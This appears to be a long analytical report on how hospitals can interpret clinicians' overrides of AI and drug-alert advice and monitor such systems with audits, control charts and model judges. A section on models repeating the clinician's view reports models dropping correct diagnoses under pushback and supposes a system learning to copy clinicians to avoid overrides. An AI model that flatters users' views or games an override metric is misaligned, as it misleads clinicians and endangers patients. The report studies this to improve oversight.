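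Yesil blames exhaustion, but the figures do not prove it. Doctors may also use the tool less late in a shift because the department is busier or because they are finishing cases they have already thought through. Nor does tiredness easily explain the fall from week to week, which may mean that the novelty wore off or that doctors found the answers less useful than the reviewers did. Doctors did keep using the tool, and the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they may have saved it for questions where they expected it to help.

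The study found no clear effect on how quickly the department worked. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. The tool was used so little by the end that even a very helpful one might have made no visible difference.

Use can also rise over time, as it did in Penda's clinics between July and September 2024. By September, clinicians were pressing the button in more than 60% of consultations at 7 of the 16 clinics. Clinical officers may have had more to gain from a second opinion than doctors in a large hospital. For a tool like SHAKED, a hospital needs to know both how often its answers are right and how often doctors open it late in a shift. If they consult it for one patient in ten, it can only prevent errors with that tenth of patients.

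## What does an override reveal about the safety of the advice?

An override rate alone cannot show whether a system gives good advice. In the Seoul emergency department, physicians overrode 93% of a sample of drug alerts, and reviewers almost always agreed with the physicians. Prescribers in Boston overrode 78% of warnings about drugs that can harm patients with weak kidneys, and reviewers disagreed with most of those overrides. When a system's advice is mostly sound, as the language model's was in the Kenyan trial, most overrides reject advice that reviewers consider safe.

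### High override rates for drug alerts

The often-quoted range of override rates, 46% to 96%, comes from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies. These rates have stayed high over time. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* lists rates of 88%, 95% and 58% in early studies and 91%, 94% and 96% in recent ones. At the hospital it studied, clinicians overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings.

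Across the studies in the 2020 review, chart reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For allergy alerts, the range was 63% to 100%, and doctors often explained that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. For drug interaction alerts, it was 0% to 95%. Differences in software are unlikely to explain all of this variation. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but each team wrote its own criteria, and some teams may have been stricter than others.

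Reviewers' judgments about whether an override was appropriate are somewhat related to harm. In an intensive care study covered by the review, there were 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Most inappropriate overrides did no harm, so a clinician may never learn that an override was a mistake.

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, examined the 4,120 kidney warnings that primary care practices in Boston received over three years. The designers had already switched off warnings for mildly reduced kidney function, so those that remained were more likely to matter. Reviewers read the charts for 289 overrides and considered only 85 (29%) appropriate. In most of those 85 cases, the patient's kidney function was close to the limit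 or had dipped only briefly.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug-interaction warnings in practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Of 496 overrides, 68% were appropriate. The others put patients at risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or heart damage.

| Alerts | Override rate | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
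| **Seoul, 20 common drug alerts** | 93% | 96% | 4 |
| **Harvard practices, drug interactions** | 60% | 68% | 19 |
| **Boston, kidney warnings** | 78% | 29% | 55 |

The figures in the last column are accurate only if the reviewed overrides were typical. They probably were not, because all three teams concentrated on alerts or prescribers with many overrides. But the differences are large, and the team that found the highest override rate also found the fewest mistaken overrides. The main problem in Seoul was the software, but a hospital that compared only override rates would conclude that the physicians there were the most careless.

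### Poor alerts or tired clinicians?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations of alert fatigue. Clinicians may receive too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, or they may gradually stop noticing alerts they see repeatedly. The data covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts.

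Each additional reminder per visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept a reminder, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. Acceptance also fell when more of the reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients were not less likely to accept reminders, and six newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time.

These results support the idea of overload, but they do not prove that tired clinicians were ignoring good advice. Nobody checked whether the reminders were useful. A fifth reminder may matter less than the first, and a repeated one may concern something the clinician has already considered and rejected. An attentive clinician would accept fewer of these too. The study also measured workload over a whole year, so its results provide little evidence about how clinicians respond to reminders on a hectic afternoon.

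Poor alerts can also lead to inattention. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out that false alarms can make overriding a habit. This may have happened in Seoul, where physicians wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. If so, the overrides logged there reflect both bad software and physicians who had stopped reading the alerts.

Some alerts fail because they reach the wrong person or come at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert for nurses that was triggered by any past diagnosis of depression in the record, whatever the reason for the current admission. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician describes dismissing a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation status because they had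 opened the chart for something else. The prompt may have been correct, and the clinician may have agreed with it.

Override rates also depend on which patients a department sees. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on warnings for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of these warnings, while doctors in family and internal medicine overrode 52%. This gap may come from differences in the patients rather than in the clinicians' attitudes. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% when the patient had not. Family doctors probably see more patients who already take these drugs.

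### What a system could learn from overrides

Hospitals usually treat a high override rate as a fault to correct. Singh and colleagues argue that overrides are also the most valuable information a system can collect. Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare two answers and making the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else makes a similar comparison, but with expert knowledge and a real patient, whose later health may show whether the override was right.

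A modification reveals much more about the advice than a plain rejection does. If a system recommends 10 mg of a drug and an experienced doctor prescribes 5 mg, the change suggests that the drug was right but the dose was too high.

Each of the five types of override that Singh and colleagues distinguish calls for a different response:

| Type | Example | What the override suggests |
|---|---|---|
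| **Context** | The patient says she has not been taking her medicine, which the chart does not show | The system lacks information about the patient |
| **Judgment** | An experienced doctor rejects a heart drug because the patient's potassium is high | The recommendation may be wrong |
| **Workflow** | The doctor agrees but has no time to counsel the patient until next week | The visit was too short |
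| **Protocol** | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the drug | The system does not know the clinic's rules |
| **Capability** | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist | The clinician needs support |

Only a judgment override is direct evidence against the recommendation. Since clinicians do not label their overrides, Singh and colleagues would infer the type from what the clinician did instead, how often that clinician overrides similar advice, what other clinicians do, and any reason the clinician selects from a menu.

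Judging by the Boston data, two of these clues may be weak. In a sample of 250 overrides, prescribers chose the reason "patient has tolerated this drug in the past" 180 times, and reviewers considered only 58 of those overrides appropriate. How often a prescriber overrode warnings also made little difference, as reviewers approved of 28% of overrides by the most frequent overriders and 32% of those by the others. Cho and colleagues did not sort overrides into the five types, so the clues might still help to tell those types apart.

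The framework itself is still untested, and Singh and colleagues work for Altitude, a company that deploys such a system.

### The preference model

The framework includes a formula for the chance that a clinician prefers her own action to the recommended one:

chance = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β*D*)), where β = β₀ + β₁κ

- *D* is the value of the clinician's action minus the value of the recommended action. It is negative if the recommendation is better.
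- κ is the clinician's capability in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1.
- β₀ and β₁ are positive numbers that determine how consistently clinicians choose the better action and how much capability matters.

Suppose β₀ is 1, β₁ is 4 and the clinician's own action is better by 0.5. A clinician with a capability of 0.2 then prefers her own action 71% of the time, and one with a capability of 0.9 prefers it 91% of the time. If the clinician's own action is worse by 0.5, she prefers it 29% of the time with a capability of 0.2 and 9% of the time with a capability of 0.9. The chance that she prefers her own action always rises with the value of that action, but it rises with capability only when her action is better.

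A learning system would use the formula in reverse. It would estimate which action is more valuable from what many clinicians chose, giving more weight to the choices of more capable clinicians.

In Singh and colleagues' framework, "value" depends on how the clinic is paid as well as on benefit to the patient, because a referral may earn money under one contract and lose it under another. They argue that override data are useful only where payers reward good outcomes. This argument is plausible, but it also suits their business, since they developed the framework under that kind of contract.

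### How correct advice could disappear

The main example is a 67-year-old patient with heart failure. Guidelines recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. The system recommends it too, but 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override the advice and refer the patient to a cardiologist because they lack the confidence to start the drug themselves.

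A system that only counted responses would count 35 against the drug and 15 for it. It would then favour a referral and stop recommending the drug, although the drug was the right advice. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias". It is most likely to affect advice that is correct but hard to carry out, which is where less experienced clinicians most need help.

Weighting can prevent this. With the numbers used above, a clinician with a capability of 0.2 has a weight of 1.8 and one with a capability of 0.9 has a weight of 4.6. If each response counts in proportion to its weight, the 35 overrides add up to 63 and the 15 acceptances to 69, so the system narrowly keeps the recommendation. But if it mistakenly rates the 15 capable clinicians at 0.6, their total falls to 51 and the correct advice disappears. (The full training rule applies the weight twice, so it could tolerate larger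 mistakes.)

The formula also fits the example poorly. When the recommendation is better, *D* is negative, and the chance of an override is below 50% for every clinician. Yet in the example 70% of clinicians override good advice. Under the formula, a clinician with little capability chooses almost at random, but a nurse practitioner who has never started a drug may refer every such patient. Giving these overrides less weight helps, but the system still counts them as evidence against the drug.

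A clinician's capability is also hard to estimate. The proposed method rates clinicians partly by how well their choices match what the system already rates as valuable. A doctor who correctly sees that the system is wrong could therefore receive a low rating, and her objections would count for less. Singh and colleagues recognize this circularity and propose checking the system against patients' outcomes. Those outcomes are hard to interpret, however, because a patient who goes to hospital after a referral might have gone there anyway.

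They also imagine override rates for the heart drug of 15% among experienced doctors, 55% among mid-career nurse practitioners and 80% among early-career nurse practitioners. They would attribute the increase to a lack of capability. The same pattern could arise if the experienced doctors' patients were better suited to the drug, or if those doctors had more help with monitoring it. In practice, nurse practitioners may also override less often than doctors. In the New York clinics, Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, although both groups accepted fewer than 1% of them.

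Experienced clinicians can also share the same error. If they all learned the same outdated practice, giving their judgment more weight would teach it to the system faster.

### Testing overrides on Kenyan red alerts

Most overrides of red alerts in the Kenyan trial were of advice that reviewers did not consider unsafe or inappropriate. Reviewers considered 42 of 1,000 answers unsafe or inappropriate, and clinicians did not follow 232. Even if clinicians had overridden all 42 of the bad answers, those would have made up only 18% of the overrides.

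The actual overlap was smaller. Agweyu and colleagues also show how clinicians responded to answers of each quality:

| Reviewers' rating | Followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe and appropriate** | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| **Neutral** | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| **Unsafe or inappropriate** | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| **Total** | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

Only 17 of the 232 overrides (7%) were of unsafe or inappropriate advice. The clinicians showed some ability to recognize such advice, rejecting 40% of it compared with 22% of the other answers. But the other answers were so much more common that they still made up most of the rejections.

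An override therefore raised the probability that an answer was bad from 4% to 7%. In Seoul, it raised the probability that an alert was irrelevant from 93% to 96%. Both increases were about 3 percentage points, so the probability that overridden advice was poor depended mostly on the overall quality of the advice. As models improve, an override becomes less likely to indicate an error. If a newer model gave unsafe advice in only 1% of red alerts and clinicians responded as before, fewer than 2% of their overrides would be of unsafe advice.

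The reviewers may have judged the clinicians too harshly. They considered only 18 of the 232 overrides justified, but like the academic physicians in the Nigerian study, they had not seen the patients. If one in ten of the 206 rejected answers rated "safe" was wrong for the patient, the share of overrides that were responses to bad advice would rise from 7% to about 16%, and clinicians would still have rejected sound advice in most cases.

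### What acceptance hides

Full acceptance was also a poor sign of safety. Of the 195 answers the Kenyan clinicians followed completely, 9 (4.6%) were unsafe or inappropriate, about the same share as among all 1,000 answers.

Automation bias is one reason acceptance is weak evidence that advice is safe. Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The first accepts 95% of both right and wrong advice out of habit, so she accepts 950 recommendations, including 95 wrong ones. The second accepts 95% of the right advice but only 20% of the wrong advice, so she accepts 875, including 20 wrong ones. Their acceptance rates are 95% and 87.5%, but the first doctor accepts almost five times as many wrong recommendations.

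When clinicians accept advice out of habit, a system that learns from their responses may count those acceptances as approval. Singh and colleagues warn that this is a particular danger in the first weeks, before outcomes are available, because the system would learn to favor whatever it already recommends.

A log can record an alert as accepted when the physician overrode it. In an earlier study that relied on logs, Park and colleagues had found an override rate of 62% at the same hospital. When they read the charts, they found that physicians often cancelled an order after an alert and then entered it again within 48 hours, which the log had counted as an acceptance. Physicians had overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts in the sample that the log recorded as accepted. Re-entered orders do not explain the whole increase from 62% to 93%, because the chart review also covered alert types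 that physicians often overrode, and the hospital had changed its drug database.

Training a system on overrides could also make its omissions harder to find. Singh and colleagues describe an organization whose clinicians have learned to send too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override recommendations to refer, so the system makes fewer referral recommendations. Some patients who need a cardiologist then get worse, but nothing links their decline to the missing advice. The override rate falls, and the system appears to be improving.

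### Models that repeat the clinician's view

A clinician may also accept advice because the model has copied it from her. Lopez and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving models published cases, first alone and then with an expert clinician's reasoning. They still instructed the models to analyze the cases themselves.

| Share of simulations with at least three items in common | Model alone | After seeing the clinician's reasoning |
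|---|---|---|
| **Possible diagnoses** | 65.8% | 93.5% |
| **Recommended next steps** | 20.3% | 53.8% |

Copying does not explain all of this increase. The expert's list included the right diagnosis, and a good argument should change a model's answer. After seeing the list, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Lopez and colleagues could not separate better reasoning from repetition of the list.

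The effect was larger with physicians' answers from Everett and colleagues' trial. At least three of GPT-4o's diagnoses matched the physician's in 8.3% of simulations when the model worked alone, and in 79.4% after it was given the physician's answer.

In a further test, a simulated clinician argued against a model's diagnosis, and models differed greatly in how often they changed it. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one every time the clinician argued for it, but it also switched from the right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was correct. Versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering gave up a right diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted a valid correction in only 26% to 28% of cases.

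Unexpectedly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician simply asserted a wrong one (74% of cases) than when the clinician gave reasons for it (43%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that the model may examine explicit reasons more critically and treat a bare assertion as a professional's judgment.

A system that learns from overrides could learn to copy clinicians, because agreeing with them is the easiest way to avoid being overridden. Suppose a doctor's own plan is wrong in 20 of 100 cases. An independent model disagrees with 16 of the wrong plans and 8 of the right ones, and the doctor rejects its advice in half of each group. She overrides it 12 times, and it corrects 8 of her errors but introduces 4 new ones. A model that mostly copies her disagrees with only 4 of the wrong plans and 2 of the right ones. If she again rejects half of each, she overrides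 it 3 times, and it corrects 2 errors but introduces 1. Her override rate is 3% with the copying model, compared with 12% with the independent one, but she makes 19 errors instead of 16.

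## How can overrides be used to monitor a system?

A hospital can use overrides to decide which recommendations to examine, but a steady override rate does not mean that the advice is still safe. In the example below, harmful advice doubles while overrides rise by less than 5%. To notice such a change within weeks, a hospital also has to audit the advice that clinicians accepted.

Many hospitals do little monitoring of any kind. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI systems after introducing them in 2024, and most of those hospitals did not check continuously for changes. A senior clinician interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that about five years earlier, "we weren't monitoring anything".

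*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's monitoring plans, which state what staff will measure, when they will review it, who must act and what that person should do. The plans cover whether the software runs properly, whether its output stays accurate and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes that monitoring under Article 72 of the Act should include how physicians override a system, as well as its errors and any harm to patients.

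### What to log

A useful log lets a reviewer reconstruct what the clinician saw and did. Suppose Anna Berg's doctor overrides the warning about simvastatin:

| Entry | Berg's case | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice** | Full text of the warning and its severity | To judge what the doctor actually read |
| **Model version** | Version and instructions in use that day | To link a change in the rates to an update |
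| **Model's input** | Medication list that includes simvastatin | To tell a model's error from an outdated record |
| **Time viewed** | Open for two seconds | To see whether she could have read it |
| **Action** | Clarithromycin prescribed, simvastatin unchanged | To separate overrides from modifications |
| **Reason** | "Patient no longer takes this drug" | To find information that the record lacks |
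| **Outcome** | No muscle pain after 14 days | To find possible injuries |

The log should record the final prescription as the physician's action, because physicians in Seoul often cancelled an order after an alert and entered it again later. It should also include visits in which the system gave no advice, because reviewers cannot find omissions without them.

A short menu makes reasons easier to record, but it can omit the clinician's actual reason. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform at two NHS trusts with software that reads chest X-rays. Readers who rejected the software's output had to give incorrect input, incorrect results or poor quality as the reason. A similar menu for treatment advice would have no suitable option for a doctor who agreed with the advice but had no time to act on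 it. The five types of override that Singh and colleagues distinguish would make a better menu, although clinicians may still pick whichever reason is quickest.

The same study shows why a hospital should keep its logs for a long time. The platform stored raw data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted one trust's data after that, so they could not reanalyze two of the three kinds of monitoring there. An injury from bad advice may take much longer than 30 days to discover.

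### Splitting the rates and setting limits

A single override rate for the whole system can hide a serious problem in a small part of it. Suppose a system gives 2,000 recommendations a week and clinicians normally override 400. The recommendations include 100 warnings about life-threatening drug combinations, of which clinicians normally override 10. If a fault makes many of these warnings wrong and clinicians override 20 instead, the total rises only to 410. Counting overrides of these warnings separately would make the change much easier to notice.

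Hospitals should therefore calculate override rates by task and severity, and also by clinician over a month or more, because one clinician may receive too few recommendations in a week for a useful rate. A clinician who overrides nothing deserves as much attention as one who overrides nearly everything.

The next step is to decide how much the weekly count can vary before somebody investigates. If clinicians override each of *n* recommendations independently with probability *p*, the expected count is *np* and its standard deviation is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). For 2,000 recommendations a week and a 20% override rate, the expected count is 400 and the standard deviation is about 17.9. Control limits set three standard deviations from the expected count are about 346 and 454. The count would reach 454 or more by chance about once in 12 years.

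Real counts usually vary more than this formula predicts, because one sceptical doctor on duty can produce many overrides in the same week. A hospital should therefore estimate the variation from its own records, using a period in which audits found the advice acceptable. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating limits regularly and after major changes to a system. More charts also mean more false alarms. With 60 charts and limits like these, a hospital could expect a false alarm about every ten weeks.

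An override rate that falls below the lower limit also needs an explanation, since it could mean that the advice has improved or that clinicians are checking it less carefully. Luis and colleagues measured how often eight readers accepted the X-ray software's output in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other, which the researchers interpret as a sign of growing automation bias. But the agreement figures do not show whether the accepted outputs were right, so the readers may have learned that the software was reliable. The readers were reviewing old X-rays, and the company that makes the platform took part in the study.

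### When harmful advice doubles

Suppose that 4% of the 2,000 weekly recommendations are harmful. Clinicians override 42% of the harmful advice, the share that Kenyan clinicians kept out of the record in 2024, and about 19% of the rest. Then an update to the model doubles the harmful share to 8%:

| Per week | 4% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful recommendations** | 80 | 160 |
| **Overrides of harmful advice** | 34 | 67 |
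| **Overrides of other advice** | 366 | 351 |
| **Total overrides** | 400 | 418 |
| **Harmful advice not overridden** | 46 | 93 |

The expected total of 418 is well below the limit of 454. The chance of an alarm in any one week is about 3%, so the hospital would wait about 37 weeks on average for one. By then, clinicians would have let through about 1,700 more harmful recommendations than before the update.

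A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart does better because it adds up small excesses from week to week. The hospital could add the number of overrides above 409 each week, subtract any shortfall without letting the total go below zero, and investigate when the total passes 90. With 418 overrides a week, the total would grow by about 9 a week and reach 90 after about ten weeks. False alarms would be no more frequent than with the weekly limit.

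Every control chart involves a trade-off between detecting changes quickly and avoiding false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) reports simulations of CUSUM monitoring for clinical risk models. The most sensitive setting detected an artificial change in 41 of 48 runs, with a median delay of zero, but gave false alarms in 11 runs. The least sensitive setting gave false alarms in 3 runs, but it detected the change in 38 and had a median delay of two monitoring periods. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes the traditional way to choose a chart, which is to fix the acceptable time between false alarms and then compare how quickly each chart detects a real change.

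Even a better chart cannot show why overrides changed. If clinicians became slightly more sceptical and overrode 20% of the other advice instead of 19%, total overrides would rise by about as much as they do when harmful advice doubles. If clinicians became slightly more trusting and overrode 18%, harmful advice could double while total overrides stayed at 400.

### Auditing accepted advice

A random audit measures harmful advice directly. Each week, reviewers examine 200 of the 2,000 recommendations, whatever the clinician did with them. They should find about 8 harmful recommendations before the update and 16 after it. The table compares the audit with the override count, assuming for now that the reviewers make no mistakes:

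| Alarm each week at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of an alarm after harmful advice doubles |
|---|---|---|
| **454 overrides out of 2,000** | 0.2% | 3% |
| **17 harmful out of 200 audited** | 0.3% | 43% |
| **14 harmful out of 200 audited** | 3% | 74% |

With the limit at 17, the audit has about a 90% chance of raising an alarm within four weeks, compared with about 10% for the override count. But at five minutes per recommendation, 200 reviews a week take reviewers about 17 hours. A small clinic could review 50 a week and combine the results from four weeks, but it would learn of the problem later.

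In this example, auditing only overrides would work well if clinicians recognized the new errors as often as the old ones, because overrides contain a larger share of harmful advice. The expected number of harmful recommendations among 200 audited overrides would rise from 17 to 32, and the chance of an alarm in a week would be about 75%. But if the 80 additional harmful recommendations were so plausible that clinicians accepted every one, total overrides would fall from 400 to about 385, and an audit of overrides would find almost no more harm than before. The random audit would still find about 16 harmful recommendations, most of them accepted.

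To find omissions, reviewers have to read the record of the whole visit and note any advice that the patient needed but the system did not give. They should write down what they would have done before reading the system's advice, because seeing it first probably inflated agreement in the English medication study by Normand and colleagues. The hospital should also hide from reviewers whether the treating clinician followed the advice, because a colleague's acceptance might influence their verdict.

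### When reviewers disagree

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked ten people with clinical backgrounds to rate the same 50 decisions by AI systems about hospital patients with heart problems, and measured the raters' agreement using kappa. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable.

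An AI judge had already marked all 50 decisions as errors, so the sample contained few clear examples of good advice, which may have lowered agreement. But physicians who rated ordinary visits for Korom and colleagues agreed no better, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29 on whether a visit contained an error.

Disagreement on this scale makes an audit much less likely to detect a rise in harmful advice. Suppose each reviewer recognizes 80% of harmful recommendations but also calls 5% of harmless ones harmful. Two such reviewers would have a kappa of about 0.29 if their mistakes were independent. When 4% of the advice is harmful, a reviewer would flag about 16 of 200 recommendations, and about 10 of those would be harmless. If the share of harmful advice doubled, the reviewer would flag about 22. With alarm limits recalculated for these reviewers, the chance of detecting the doubling in a given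 week would be 11%, compared with 43% for reviewers who made no mistakes.

More reviews would help. If the hospital could do 600 reviews a week, it could have three people judge each of 200 recommendations and take the majority view, which would give a 30% chance of an alarm. Reviewing 600 different recommendations once each would raise the chance to 42%. One review per recommendation is therefore better for a weekly count, provided the same people keep doing the reviews. Otherwise, a change to stricter reviewers could be mistaken for a decline in the model's performance.

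Having several reviewers matters more when the hospital has to decide whether a particular recommendation was harmful. In their main study, Chen and colleagues had three people rate each decision, and a senior physician reviewed the 23% of decisions on which the raters disagreed widely. Senior physicians also checked a random sample of the other decisions, and disagreed with the raters about whether a decision was acceptable or safe in only 2% of them.

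A team that audits its own system may also apply a lenient standard. Before expanding AI Consult, Penda's quality team rated 99 randomly chosen answers from the version with the button and found none unsafe. A later review by Kenyan doctors found harmful advice from that version in 7.8% of encounters. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful answers in a random sample of 99 would be about 1 in 3,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The advice or its use may have changed between the two reviews, or the two teams may have defined harm differently.

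### Can another model do the audit?

A second language model could grade every recommendation at little cost, but such judges also make mistakes. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a model judge rated 44% of 120 answers unsafe, while most clinicians considered only 6.7% unsafe. The judge flagged every answer that most clinicians considered unsafe, but only 15% of its flags were correct. Using it as a filter would have more than halved the number of answers people had to read.

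Other judges miss far more. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of pediatric decision support in which judges that gave only a pass or fail verdict passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians rated unsafe. It also cites tests in which judges could hardly tell a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. This weakness is serious because omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

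The judge's instructions can affect its verdicts as much as the advice it is reviewing. In one audit of commercial note-writing software, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79%. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend keeping the judge's version and instructions unchanged, having clinicians review a random sample of the cases it passed, and using a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to track how often clinicians disagree with it.

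### Test cases and patients' outcomes

A set of test cases with known answers can reveal a faulty update before it reaches patients. The hospital runs the same cases through each new version and compares the results. For the prescription checker, the set should include simvastatin under both its generic and brand names. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggested in a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI that developers could repeat such tests when they modify a device. But a fixed set cannot show how the system handles new kinds of patient, and a developer who sees the cases can tune the model to them.

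A hospital can also measure how well clinicians catch errors by putting known errors into training cases, since it cannot give wrong advice about real patients. If ten clinicians each see five wrong recommendations and reject 42% of them, the uncertainty is roughly 14 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a large decline, although clinicians may be more alert in a test than at the end of a shift.

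Outcomes are a poor early warning because most bad advice does no visible harm. In the example, clinicians let through about 46 more harmful recommendations a week after the update. If one in 20 of these injures a patient, there are about two more injuries a week. If each of the 2,000 recommendations concerns a different patient and 2% of patients normally have bad outcomes, the weekly number of bad outcomes would rise from 40 to about 42, far below a control limit of 59.

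Many outcomes are also unknown. During Penda's rollout, only about 39% of patients answered a follow-up call eight days after their visit. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own. Hospitals still need to follow them up, because a single death can reveal a fault that no chart would show. Whenever a patient dies or has an unplanned admission soon after a visit, staff should check what the system advised and whether anyone saw the advice.

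### Errors that clinicians and models share

A clinician is most likely to catch a model's error in a case that she would have solved correctly herself. Amoei and colleagues therefore propose measuring how often the two are wrong in the same cases. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, the model works from the same information, and reviewers compare both with a standard chosen in advance. The table sets out their hypothetical 1,000 cases, mentioned earlier:

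| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 of the 1,000 cases (9.5% × 7.5%). Both are actually wrong in 15, about twice as many, so the clinicians are a weaker check on the model than they would be with independent errors. Software has the same problem. Amoei and colleagues cite an experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

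An update can make a model more accurate but make the decisions that clinicians reach with it less safe. Suppose a new version is wrong in 60 of 1,000 cases instead of 75, which raises its accuracy from 92.5% to 94%, but the number of cases in which the clinician is also wrong doubles from 15 to 30. Overrides may fall too, because clinicians may now make the same mistakes as the model and so agree with it.

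Auditing for shared errors takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a system if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as independence predicts, and treating an audit as inconclusive if its margin of error includes that limit. Under this rule, even a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. At 200 cases a week, collecting 20,000 would take almost two years, and the model would probably have changed by then. A hospital could use a looser limit, or look for large overlaps in its most dangerous types of case. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind from a hospital's own cases.

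### Penda's "left in red" rate

Penda measured how clinicians responded to alerts by tracking the share of visits "left in red". A visit counts as left in red if the last check of any part of the record produced a red alert. AI Consult checks the record again after a change, so a red alert normally turns yellow or green once the clinician has dealt with the problem. A high left-in-red rate can mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them or chose to reject them.

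During the rollout, AI Consult also ran with its alerts hidden for clinicians who did not have the tool, so that Penda could compare the two groups. At first, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so the visible alerts were having little effect. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good before it began coaching clinicians. It used clinicians' rates to decide whom to coach, and the rankings it shared surprised many clinicians. The rate fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. But it rose again towards the end among the clinicians with the highest rates, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest in the tool.

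The rate is a reasonable guide to where coaching might help. The table shows how often physicians found an error, depending on the final color for that part of the visit:

| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis** | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| **Treatment** | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
| **Choice of tests** | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

The share of alerts left unresolved would be a bad target. Physicians found no treatment error in about a third of the visits with a red alert for treatment, so clinicians may often have been right to leave the alert unresolved. Physicians also found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended in green. For tests, error rates did not clearly differ by alert color, so pressure to clear those alerts could lead to more tests without better care.

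A clinician under pressure to leave no visits in red can clear an alert by correcting the treatment, but also by following bad advice or rewording the note. By the end of the rollout, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red, but it is impossible to tell from the rate whether they were excellent clinicians or too obedient to the model. Some red-alert advice in the later trial was unsafe or inappropriate, so clinicians should sometimes reject it. Coaches could avoid encouraging obedience by reviewing a few of each clinician's visits and praising justified rejections as well as corrections.

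### Investigating an alarm and switching the system off

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after incidents, software updates and sudden changes in performance. Its warning signs include clusters of overrides and changes in how long clinicians take to handle the output. An investigation should also begin when an audit or a CUSUM crosses its limit, or when an old fault reappears in the test cases.

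When the override rate changes, investigators should first check whether the log is working and whether a model, a clinic protocol or the staff changed at about the same time. They can then read a sample of accepted and overridden advice from before and after the rate changed. If overrides rose because a clinic adopted a new antibiotic policy, the hospital should update the system's instructions. If the advice got worse after a model update, the hospital should return to the previous version.

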